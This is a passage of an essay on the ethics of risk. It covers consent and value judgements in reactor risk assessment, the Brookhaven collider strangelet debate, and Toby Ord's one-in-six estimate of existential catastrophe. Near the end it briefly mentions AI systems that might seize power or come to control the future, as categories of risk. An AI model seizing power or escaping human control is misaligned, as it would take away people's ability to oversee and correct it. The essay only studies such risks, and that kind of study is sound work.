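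He is more persuasive about the burden of proof. He argues that once an industry has polluted for decades, people treat the existing level of pollution as the standard for what to accept next. Scientists who insist on being 95% sure before they blame a chemical presume it harmless until then, and people go on breathing it while the research continues. Rasmussen's charts encouraged similar reasoning by comparing reactors with dam failures, fires and air crashes, as if a new danger were acceptable whenever it was smaller than the old ones. His team expressly declined to judge what was acceptable. But the NRC announced in a press release, which Hendrie later had to disown in part, that the risk was very low compared with others, and many readers would have taken that to mean it was acceptable.

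Winner also thought that the debate about safety had crowded out every other question worth asking about nuclear power, such as how much secrecy and policing a country should accept to guard its plutonium. The answer depends on how people wish to govern themselves, and the probability of a meltdown has almost no bearing on it.

### Consent, and the judgements inside the numbers

In one American survey, only 10 to 12% of people said they would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste site. People in the industry attribute this to ignorance and paranoia. In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) grants that many people know little science, but denies that this fully explains their reluctance. She objects mainly that companies and governments impose such dangers on people without their free, informed consent, which people can rationally resent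 even when the danger is small.

She divides risk assessment into three stages, in which analysts identify a hazard, estimate the harm and decide whether it is acceptable. She rejects both the view that the last stage is simply a matter of culture and the view that experts can settle it with a rule, such as ignoring anything below a certain probability. Experts often contrast the public's "perceived risk" with "actual risk", by which they usually mean the average yearly probability of death. But choosing death as the harm to count, and an average as the way to count it, is a value judgement. Rasmussen's one in five billion is such an average, so it is the same for a family at the plant's fence as for one twenty miles away, and the same for a family that wanted the plant as for one that voted against it.

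If every resident had a veto, nothing would be built, so a workable version of consent might be a local vote, with compensation and honest information. The failings that Lewis found would then matter for consent as well as for technical accuracy. Rasmussen's summary played down how uncertain the figures were, so a town that agreed to a reactor because of it would not have given informed consent.

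Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, looks for value judgements earlier in the process, in the models themselves. *The Songlines of Risk* (Jasanoff 1999) discusses judgements about causes, responsibility and ignorance. Regulators have usually assessed one chemical at a time, which makes it easy to overlook combined risks, such as those faced by asbestos workers who smoke or poor districts with several polluters. They also tend to locate danger in things rather than people, because things are easier to control. When the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, news coverage focused on a rubber ring that failed in the cold, but managers had decided to launch in those conditions, and the engineers' worries never reached the top. On ignorance, she describes two British analysts who urged scientists to admit that they could not know some things, at about the same time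 as a leading American ecologist was urging his colleagues to be bolder in describing their uncertainty. She attributes the difference to how the two countries justify official decisions.

Jasanoff concludes that experts and laypeople alike construct risk out of history and experience. This can't be the whole truth, because whether floodwater reaches a generator does not depend on anyone's culture. Many of her examples are also reasons to build better models. For example, an analyst can study smokers separately or add operator fatigue to a fault tree.

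Even a very good model leaves some choices open. In *The Hazards of Risk Assessment*, the biologist Barry Commoner gives the example of AAF, a chemical that causes liver cancer in rats but not in guinea pigs, because only the rats have an enzyme that activates it. People have widely varying amounts of the enzyme. A safety standard based on rats will protect the most vulnerable people, while one based on an average of all the animals will protect the average person but leave some others exposed. American budget officials had recommended the average as more accurate. Commoner replied that they were deciding whom to protect, which is a moral choice. He was right, because more data on rats would not settle that choice.

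### Meltdown and waste

Athanassoulis and Ross condemned the mother's bet whether or not her horse won. They would likewise judge a reactor by how its owners decided to run it, and by whether the people who make the decision and benefit from it are also the ones in danger. Imagine two power companies whose reactors have the same chance of melting down. One has inspected its pipes carefully and told the neighbours what it found. The other has skipped inspections because the fines are cheaper, and its reactor is no more dangerous only because it happens to have a safer design. The expected loss is the same, but the second company is greedy and careless.

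In an online lecture in September 2013, mainly about settling space, the philosopher Tony Milligan applied this way of thinking to nuclear power. GCRI's *Tony Milligan Gives Lecture on Virtue Ethics*, by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reports his comparison of meltdowns and nuclear waste. A meltdown mostly harms the community that used the reactor's electricity, while the waste mostly harms other people, including many generations not yet born. A just person would notice this difference, so the danger from waste may be more unjust than the danger of a meltdown, even if its expected harm is smaller.

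Suppose that over its lifetime a reactor is expected to kill ten people through accidents, all of them its customers, and four through its waste, all of them born long after it closes. Measured by expected loss, the accidents are the larger problem. Milligan's comparison suggests that the four deaths may be the greater injustice, since those people got no electricity from the reactor and had no say in the risk. It doesn't follow that the waste should come first. If a company could afford to halve only one of the two dangers, halving the accident risk would save five people and halving the waste risk would save two, and the three extra lives would be a strong reason to deal with the accidents.

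Meltdowns are also less local than the comparison assumes. Rasmussen's team thought that after the largest accident, officials might have to test milk and other produce over about 14,500 square miles. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the British government restricted sales of sheep from hill farms in Wales for a quarter of a century, though those farmers had never used Chernobyl's electricity. Later generations do gain something from nuclear power, since they may inherit a richer country, and a cooler one than if their ancestors had burned coal. Burning coal harms people now through its smoke and later generations through its carbon dioxide, so justice towards the unborn could even favour reactors.

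Still, people near a reactor can protest, move, sue or vote, at least in a democracy, while people in the distant future can do nothing about what we leave them. Plutonium-239, which is found in used fuel, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, far longer than any government has lasted. An assessment limited to reactor accidents leaves most of this out. Lewis and colleagues listed waste disposal among the separate issues on which the future of nuclear power would depend.

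Baum, who remained a committed consequentialist after the lecture, observed that the two approaches agree about the very worst dangers. A global catastrophe would have the largest expected loss and would also be very unjust, because it would fall on people everywhere and on later generations. He may be right, but this agreement helps less with smaller dangers such as buried waste, where expected loss and injustice can lead to different conclusions.

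### What the defenders can answer

Risk analysts can fairly reply to the charge that their numbers hide judgements by pointing out that other people can check the numbers. Commoner wrote mainly to attack risk assessment, but one of his examples supports this reply. In 1982 New York City's sanitation department estimated that dioxin from a planned incinerator in Brooklyn would give the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of 0.13 in a million, well below the usual guideline of one in a million. Commoner's research centre found that the department had ignored several toxic forms of dioxin and overlooked that people swallow dust as well as breathe it. The centre's own estimate was 29 in a million. The city's next consultant corrected most of the same errors and arrived at 5.9 in a million.

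A later consultant lowered the figure to 0.78 by assuming the dust would mix with the top ten centimetres of soil. As Commoner pointed out, dioxin hardly sinks into soil, and Brooklyn is mostly paved. Nobody could have exposed this mistake if officials had simply declared the incinerator safe. But such checking works when both sides can afford experts and the decision is still open. Here the residents needed a research centre on their side, and the city had chosen the incinerator before anyone assessed it.

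The defenders can also build fairness into the calculation. In the example of the ten customers and the four later people, an analyst could multiply each death of someone who neither agreed nor benefited by a weight, *w*. The waste then counts as worse when *w* is above 2.5, because 4*w* is then greater than 10. This usefully makes people state how much fairness matters to them. It also draws attention to weights that analysts may be using already. Economists commonly discount future costs, and at 3% a year a death 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of a death today. People who find that absurd can refuse to discount lives, but only if they know the analyst has done so.

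Weighting some deaths more heavily than others works less well as a way to account for consent. If a company builds a reactor without asking the town, it still lacks the residents' consent, even if its risk analysis counts each of their deaths as 2.5 deaths. Correctly predicting that most residents would have said yes is no substitute for asking them either.

Refusing to count lives can also lead to more deaths. Shrader-Frechette reports that American safety rules at one time assumed a cost of $30,000 for each motorist saved and $5 million for each steelworker. If more motorists could still be saved at $30,000 each, the money spent on saving one steelworker could have saved more than 160 of them. There may be reasons to spend more on the steelworker, who perhaps has no other job to go to, but nobody can weigh those reasons without knowing how many motorists the same money could save.

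The American judge Stephen Breyer concluded that public fears had distorted the government's priorities, and he wanted to give a small, respected and somewhat independent group of experts the authority to correct those priorities. Jasanoff objects that the US Environmental Protection Agency had tried working in private and lost public trust, which it could regain only by opening its scientific advice to public view. She prefers to let the public take part from the start, including in choosing what to measure. Her arrangement seems better, and it needs the analysts' figures as much as Breyer's would.

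Winner's advice to stay out of risk analysis is bad when every option kills somebody. To choose between a reactor and a coal plant, people have to estimate the deaths from both, and Lewis and colleagues sensibly recommended similar studies of other ways of generating electricity. Americans would have learned more from those studies than from a comparison with meteors. Winner's complaint about the burden of proof still holds, as does Commoner's point that somebody must choose whom a standard protects.

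Shrader-Frechette's demand for consent holds up best, because better estimates would not satisfy it. The NRC now combines probabilities with what it calls qualitative engineering judgement. That is a reasonable response to Lewis, but an engineer's judgement cannot replace the agreement of the people who live near a reactor. For waste, even a perfect vote would leave out most of those in danger, because they are not yet born. The people who use the electricity can only decide how much waste to make, how deep to bury it and how much of the cost to pay themselves. A later generation could fairly judge them on those decisions even if the waste never leaks.

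## The Brookhaven collider: may anyone take a tiny chance with the whole Earth?

In 1999 some people feared that an experiment physicists were about to run at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, might destroy the Earth. The laboratory had built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light, about 200 billion times over ten years. People who live near a reactor can campaign against it or move away, but nobody could move away from this risk. The physicists who reviewed the danger were convinced that it was negligible. Their critics didn't claim that a disaster was likely, but asked how unlikely it had to be and who had the right to decide.

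According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Frank Wilczek was trying to calm fears that RHIC might create a black hole when he added that it might produce "strangelets". He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the story spread through the media and caused alarm. Brookhaven then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters.

### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

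Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Physicists have speculated that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet is a tiny lump of this matter. If it had a negative charge, it would attract the positively charged nuclei around it, absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole planet. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and stay harmlessly in the collider's wall.

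In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage, collisions would have to be able to produce such lumps, and the lumps would have to have a negative charge. The reviewers doubted all four. Astronomers had searched hard for strange matter and found none. Theory suggested that surface effects would make small lumps unstable. It also suggested that heavy-ion collisions were a poor way to make them, and that RHIC would be even worse at it than earlier, less powerful machines.

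The negative charge was doubtful because it would require an unusually large share of strange quarks. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000) explains in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, so a stable lump should contain relatively few of them. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe.

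### What the survival of the Moon can show

The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, so iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei in the lunar surface about 60 billion times a second, at energies like those of the older machines. Over five billion years that makes about 10²⁸ collisions, none of which has destroyed the Moon.

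This comparison has two weaknesses. RHIC uses gold, and collisions between gold nuclei are so rare on the Moon that they give no useful limit. The collision products also move at different speeds. A cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet it produces flies on through the rock and may break up before it stops. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost motionless.

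Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some strangelets from these collisions would move slowly enough to survive, drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. Dar and his colleagues calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

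Kent found gaps here too. A strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth but would usually decay before reaching a star. He admitted that such possibilities were remote. In ordinary research, scientists rightly ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being true, but when the Earth is at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming.

### A bound of 120 deaths

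Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, then asked whether the bound was reassuring even if it was correct. The world had about six billion people, so

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

This is an upper bound. Kent stressed that the true risk might be far lower, and that it was zero if current theory was right. But people had presented the bound as sufficient reassurance by itself, so it has to reassure us even if the true risk is as high as the bound. Kent thought no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

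De Rujula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The number understandably felt safe to him. Kent compared it to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which is roughly 2 in 100 million and doesn't stop people from swimming. But sharks kill only a few swimmers each year, whereas the collider would have exposed everyone to the same accident. To reject Kent's multiplication, De Rujula would have to say that a death matters less when everybody else dies too.

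Dar and his colleagues also misread their own result when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound comes to 2 in a billion per year, and 500 million years at that rate gives one expected catastrophe. Jaffe and colleagues made a worse mistake in the first version of their review, when they said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". That bound allows 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, they removed the remark, recalculated their bounds and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The weakest of the new bounds was one in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths.

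In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent corrected a figure he had mistakenly doubled and guessed at how such able physicists had gone wrong. If RHIC were almost certain to produce a dangerous strangelet, then on the reviewers' most pessimistic assumptions, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so its survival rules this out. But if RHIC's chance of producing one were only one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been *e*⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. To rule out a risk with 95% confidence, the usual scientific standard, the reviewers would have had to accept a bound about three times higher, because *e*⁻³ is about 5%.

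Kent also compared the bounds with the rules for other hazards. Britain's radiation authority wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the danger until the yearly risk to the most exposed people was below one in a million. Such an accident might kill five people, so the standard allows five expected deaths per million years. For an accident that would kill six billion people, the same standard limits the risk to roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a thousand trillion. The supernova bound was about two million times higher. If we also count the 10¹⁷ people who might live before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

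Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a looser standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. It accepts an artificial risk of extinction if that risk is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that almost everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years. He was right, and applying the test to one machine at a time creates a further problem. If a thousand laboratories each ran an experiment that just passed, the combined risk would be one in a million a year, and humanity would probably destroy itself within a million years.

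### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Jaffe and colleagues could answer that they did not need the evidence from the Moon, because theory alone excluded a disaster. But that answer depends on how far we can trust the theory and the people applying it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked out how to include this doubt in the risk estimate in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with the argument sound or with the argument flawed, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. The probability of each case is the chance of being in it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe once there:

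P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion. The first row below is Ord and colleagues' illustration, and the other rows change one number at a time.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
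|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |

In the first row the overall chance is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a hundred and one in a thousand medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

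They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 involved a model error. Its designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

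RHIC had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. The same is true of humanity's survival so far.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues discuss this estimate for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was then about to open. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume this without further argument.

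I would have put "bold" the other way round for strangelets, since a bad argument often has a true conclusion.

The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found is an example. After correcting for it, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, far lower than the earlier bound. And even if the case against strangelets contained a mistake, all four conditions would still have to be met before anyone came to harm.

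Still, nobody can push this number down without limit. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in Oxford in which the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. Kent's strictest limit, 10⁻²², has the same problem. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹⁹, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that.

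Several independent arguments can give more assurance than one confident argument. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million, as in the table's last row. The main study of black holes at the LHC used three arguments in this way, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. RHIC's reviewers were in a weaker position because, as Kent noted, their inferences from the Moon and the stars depended partly on the theory those inferences were meant to support.

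The collider's results later strengthened the case that it was safe. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), the particles RHIC produced fit a model in which strangelets are very unlikely, and they count strongly against the models that had predicted strangelets. This is better evidence than the Earth's survival, but nobody had it when RHIC was switched on.

Kent and Ord's group wanted better risk analysis. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to check whether it met that limit. Ord's group wanted one team to argue for safety and another to attack the argument. All of them would have accepted a collider if an honest calculation showed that the probability of disaster was low enough.

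### Jonas and Schell refuse the bet

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas had already argued that some bets are wrong at any odds. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that no one may ever make "the existence or essence of man as a whole" a stake in what they do. The word "essence" covers another future Jonas feared, in which people survived but had lost what made them human.

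Jonas added that where forecasts conflict, we should give more weight to the bad one, for several reasons. A bold new venture is more likely to go wrong than right, because it can fail in many ways and succeed in only one. Evolution's countless errors are tolerable because each is small, but modern technology takes enormous steps and leaves little time to correct them. Technical projects also gather momentum, so people choose the first step freely but are then compelled to take the ones that follow.

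Jonas's preference for bad forecasts does more than break ties between equally serious prospects. An analyst would let a large enough benefit outweigh a small chance of ruin, but Jonas would give up even the hope of a perfect society, however well founded, to avoid an apocalypse. His claim about targets is weak as a general statement, since plenty of inventions do roughly what their makers intended. But it is reasonable to be more careful about errors that nobody can correct.

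In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) reached a similar conclusion about nuclear war. He acknowledged that humanity might survive one, for example because the two sides held back some of their weapons or because nature proved resilient. But since extinction was possible, he argued, "we have no right to gamble". He reasoned that the stake was infinite and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so morally we should treat the possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty.

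Schell's mathematics and Anders's refusal to treat the loss as finite both fail because they make every chance of extinction equally bad. If a possible extinction were morally the same as a certain one, a treaty that halved the chance of nuclear war would achieve nothing, and Schell can't have believed that.

He makes a better argument in the same passage: if we lose this gamble, nobody will get another chance. Gamblers who lose can earn more money, and engineers learned from Three Mile Island how to run reactors more safely, but nobody would learn anything from extinction. This is a strong reason to demand far more safety than we would for a smaller disaster, but it doesn't show that no probability is low enough to accept.

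### Does the ban forbid everything?

If any chance of extinction is too much, it is hard to see what anyone may do, since we cannot prove that even dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues, whose own method invites this objection, answer that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the Earth, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. The strangelet is different because physicists could describe, step by step, how switching on the collider might lead to disaster, but had no matching account of how leaving it off might do so.

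Jonas avoids the pencil problem differently, by giving priority only to dangers that are serious and sufficiently well founded, as distinct from mere pessimistic fantasies. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest question to the physicists. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no plausible reason why RHIC should produce strangelets, or why strangelets should have a negative charge. A follower of Jonas who believed them could have let RHIC run, but another might have recalled that Wilczek himself had called the production of strangelets "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". Applying the rule therefore requires a judgement of probability, even though the rule does not allow that probability to be weighed against the benefits.

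Its defenders might try to name a threshold. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was writing about artificial intelligence, and suggested the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. In a world of eight billion people, that limit allows 800 expected deaths, far more than the 120 that Kent found intolerable. Airline passengers have also agreed to take the risk, which most people endangered by a global disaster would not have done.

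A fixed number is probably the wrong kind of threshold in any case, because some precautions require much greater sacrifices than others. Kent mentions that even a positively charged strangelet might be dangerous if it reached the Sun, where gravity could force it together with other nuclei. This could happen if engineers reused parts of a detector in a solar probe. The danger is extremely remote, but keeping those parts out of solar probes would require almost no sacrifice. Giving up particle physics would be a much greater one, and Kent concedes that physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives. The chance of this may be small, but it need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

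The ban on staking humanity's existence or essence also doesn't help when every option is dangerous. Russell and Hook each believed that the other's policy might bring a permanent disaster, so the ban could not have settled which policy to choose. RHIC was an easier case because waiting would only have meant that physicists learned about quarks a little later.

This suggests a more modest ban: nobody should run an avoidable experiment if scientists can describe a way for it to end humanity, unless at least two independent arguments show that it will not. Jonas's defenders could accept this, and so could an analyst, as a practical guard against overconfidence. By this rule Brookhaven should have waited, because its second argument depended on its first and had known gaps. Kent thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could have made the bounds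 much stronger.

### Who could agree on humanity's behalf?

A single official has sometimes decided how much risk is acceptable. Before the first atomic test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and found convincing reasons why it would not. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to stop if the chance was above three in a million. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about this figure. Bethe thought Compton had made it up, and that it was far too high. If Compton did mean it, he was prepared to risk everyone on Earth at odds he had chosen himself, and wartime secrecy meant hardly anyone could object.

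RHIC was at least a public project in peacetime. But Kent understood that the American government had approved it partly because of the reviewers' original reassurances, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again after the reviewers withdrew some of them. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the old version of the paper. The reviewers deserve credit for correcting it, but the laboratory did less well, since honesty required it to tell the public as well as other physicists. As with Rasmussen's reactor study, people who agreed because of the original summary had not given informed consent.

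Even a perfectly informed vote would have been difficult to interpret. Everyone alive might well have accepted a 2-in-100-million chance of dying for the sake of physics, given the risks people take to go swimming. But they would have been consenting only to the risk of their own deaths, not to the further loss Anders described, the loss of a human world that would outlive them, and people not yet born could not have been asked.

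Jonas would not have let a vote settle the matter. He thought we ultimately answer to a duty that stands above both us and our descendants. "We consult not our successors' wishes", he wrote, since those wishes may be of our own making. If our descendants had lost their dignity and did not mind, he thought their silence would be the gravest accusation against us. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, traces this duty to Jonas's view that nature has purposes and that life is good in itself, and doubts that Jonas proved it by reason alone.

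Someone who cares about collective autonomy can reach much the same conclusion without the metaphysics, because extinction, unlike other mistakes, would leave no later generation to choose again. But people cannot be required to avoid every risk of extinction, or they would be unable to act at all.

Kent proposes agreeing on limits in advance and having outsiders apply them. This would stop the people who want to run an experiment from deciding afterwards how much danger is acceptable, though it would not amount to the consent of humanity. The outsiders should include people from countries that have no share in the work. The American government could spend its citizens' money on RHIC, but nobody in India or Brazil had authorised it to accept even a very small chance of destroying them.

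## Toby Ord's estimate of one in six: who decides what counts as the risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. His estimate was meant to cover every danger at once, whereas the physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider had to judge only one machine. Many newspapers repeated the figure. Some critics doubted that anyone could know such a thing, while others asked what Ord was counting as a catastrophe and why he should be the one to decide.

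### What the one in six contains

Ord gave a separate estimate for each kind of danger.

| Danger | Chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
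| Other dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Artificial intelligence not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |

"Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation and the loss of species. "Other dangers of human origin" includes dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments, so a machine like the Brookhaven collider would belong there.

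The column adds up to about 19%, but this slightly overstates the total risk, because humanity can lose its future only once. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 and so on, or 82%, which leaves a risk of 18%, close to one in six. *Critical review of The Precipice* points out that artificial intelligence (AI) accounts for about ten of Ord's roughly seventeen percentage points. The other dangers together come to about 9%, or one in eleven.

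These estimates are degrees of confidence, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That is about the error we should expect from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can change a number by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. If only the AI figure is wrong by a factor of three, the total could be anywhere from 12% to 36%. The researcher Michael Aird thought even this margin was too narrow. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he suggested that after years of work a person might still not know the order of magnitude of such a number.

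Ord's estimate includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, so the title of a Phys.org article, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, makes a common mistake. Aird was unsure exactly what Ord's figure of one in ten for AI covered. It might refer to a system that seizes power for itself, one that obeys a tyrant, or one that follows values people profess now but would reject on reflection. Ord wrote mostly about the first, though he also mentioned a gradual shift to a future that AI systems control. Aird suspected that several of these dangers mattered, in which case the total risk from AI could be well above one in ten.

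In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord reviewed four of his risk estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord pointed out that cutting emissions makes the world safer, while the new range is evidence that it was already safer than people had thought.

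Ord thought the nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on arms control had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. Figures this coarse are a poor guide to whether a policy is working. A treaty that cut the nuclear risk from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would be a major achievement, but the rounded estimate would stay at one in 1,000.

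### How people arrive at such numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed more than sixty published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They rated each estimation method on how well it uses the evidence and deals with uncertainty.

| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low |
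| Extrapolation from past events | Low | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low |

The best-known philosophical argument, the doomsday argument, treats the present as a random moment in human history. There is then a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of it, in which case humanity's future is at most one thirty-ninth as long as its past, or about 5,100 years for a species about 200,000 years old. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. The argument does not account for bombs or viruses, so it can only be a starting point.

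Extrapolation estimates risk by analogy with the past. For example, an analyst can use the record of small asteroid strikes to estimate how often large ones occur. For something unprecedented, the analyst can multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it, such as a laboratory worker catching a modified flu virus and the infection then escaping the laboratory. Two groups of scientists did this with the same simple model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. A short record can also mislead. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, so people might underestimate the danger. Counting near misses as well as strikes helps reduce this error.

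Bayesian networks improve on the fault trees that Rasmussen's team used for reactors because they can represent failures that are not independent, as when a flood disables both the grid and the diesel generators. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet applied one to existential risk. Large scientific models did best, but few research groups have the resources to adapt one, and their builders rarely design them for extreme outcomes.

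The remaining method is opinion, which about 45% of the sources used at least in part, including every source on AI. A few hours' training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but hardly any of those who gave estimates reported having had it. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, are much less accurate when predicting more than a year ahead. Prediction markets pay people for correct predictions, but nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction.

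Beard and colleagues would like more structured discussion. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. The researcher David Manheim tried something similar with specialists in infectious disease, asking about a natural epidemic that killed a billion people. At first they disagreed about whether this could happen. When he asked what would make it impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like, they reached reasonable agreement. Only one still ruled it out, arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

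The methods are therefore strongest for risks such as asteroids, which scientists can model well but which add almost nothing to Ord's total. More than half of the total comes from AI, a risk that people had estimated only by opinion. Beard and colleagues are making the first of the three objections, that the probabilities are unreliable, and better numbers would answer it. For AI, though, a Delphi study would still rely on opinions.

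Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) examined only how probable catastrophes are. Baum (2020) replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that analysts must also consider severity. An analyst can't say how likely a catastrophe is without saying how bad something has to be to count as one. That threshold is easy to set for extinction, but for a loss of humanity's potential it is the main point in dispute.

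### Whose potential?

Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, a moral outlook that they think has shaped the study of existential risk from the beginning. It combines transhumanism and strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, which implies that adding happy people makes the world better. Together, these ideas suggest that a technologically advanced future could hold vast numbers of superb posthuman lives, that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent this failure. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many scholars in the field accept only part of this approach.

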